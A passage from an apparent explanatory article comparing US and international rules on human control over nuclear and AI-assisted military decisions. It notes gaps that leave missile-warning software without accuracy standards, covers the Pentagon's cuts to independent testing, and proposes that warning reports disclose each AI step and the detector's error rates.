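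### What the rules cover

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known international commitment in Peru in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was political, with no means of verification, and it set no limits on the software that informs the decision.

American law is similar. The defence act that Biden signed in December 2024 made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The act also mentions weapons and the validation of orders, but not the warning that might lead a president to give an order.

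The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets policy for autonomous weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials. Because the directive is department policy, the defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes. The directive covers weapon systems, which generally do not include programs that only report a missile or recommend a target.

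| Rule | What it protects | Missile-warning software |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human involvement in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Within its scope, but with no standard of accuracy |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Human judgement over the use of force | Outside its scope unless part of a weapon system |
| US–China statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No mention |
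| US defence act, December 2024 | Nuclear safeguards, including human action to carry out a launch decision | No mention |

The Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of the Biden administration's policy, has the broadest scope because it covers actions that inform the president, but it requires only a human in the loop. In the Chinese ship case, an analyst wrote the report and officers planned the operation, and at Minab several people reviewed the target. Both processes would have satisfied a rule requiring human involvement. A person familiar with military policy told CNN that there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces.

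The Pentagon has reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office oversees realistic tests of major systems. Hegseth argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would speed up deliveries. The armed services still run their own tests, but the order left fewer people outside the programmes to question the results. In January 2026 Hegseth announced a strategy to remove barriers to AI and make it available to about 3 million military and civilian staff.

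A rule for warning could apply to the evidence instead of the launch decision. It could require any report serious enough to start a threat conference or a military operation to list the sensors and documents behind it and identify each step that an AI system performed. If the report used a learned detector, the rule could also require the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate from the latest independent test. The officers preparing to board the Chinese ship would then have known, before they sent up any aircraft, that a chatbot had identified the cargo.
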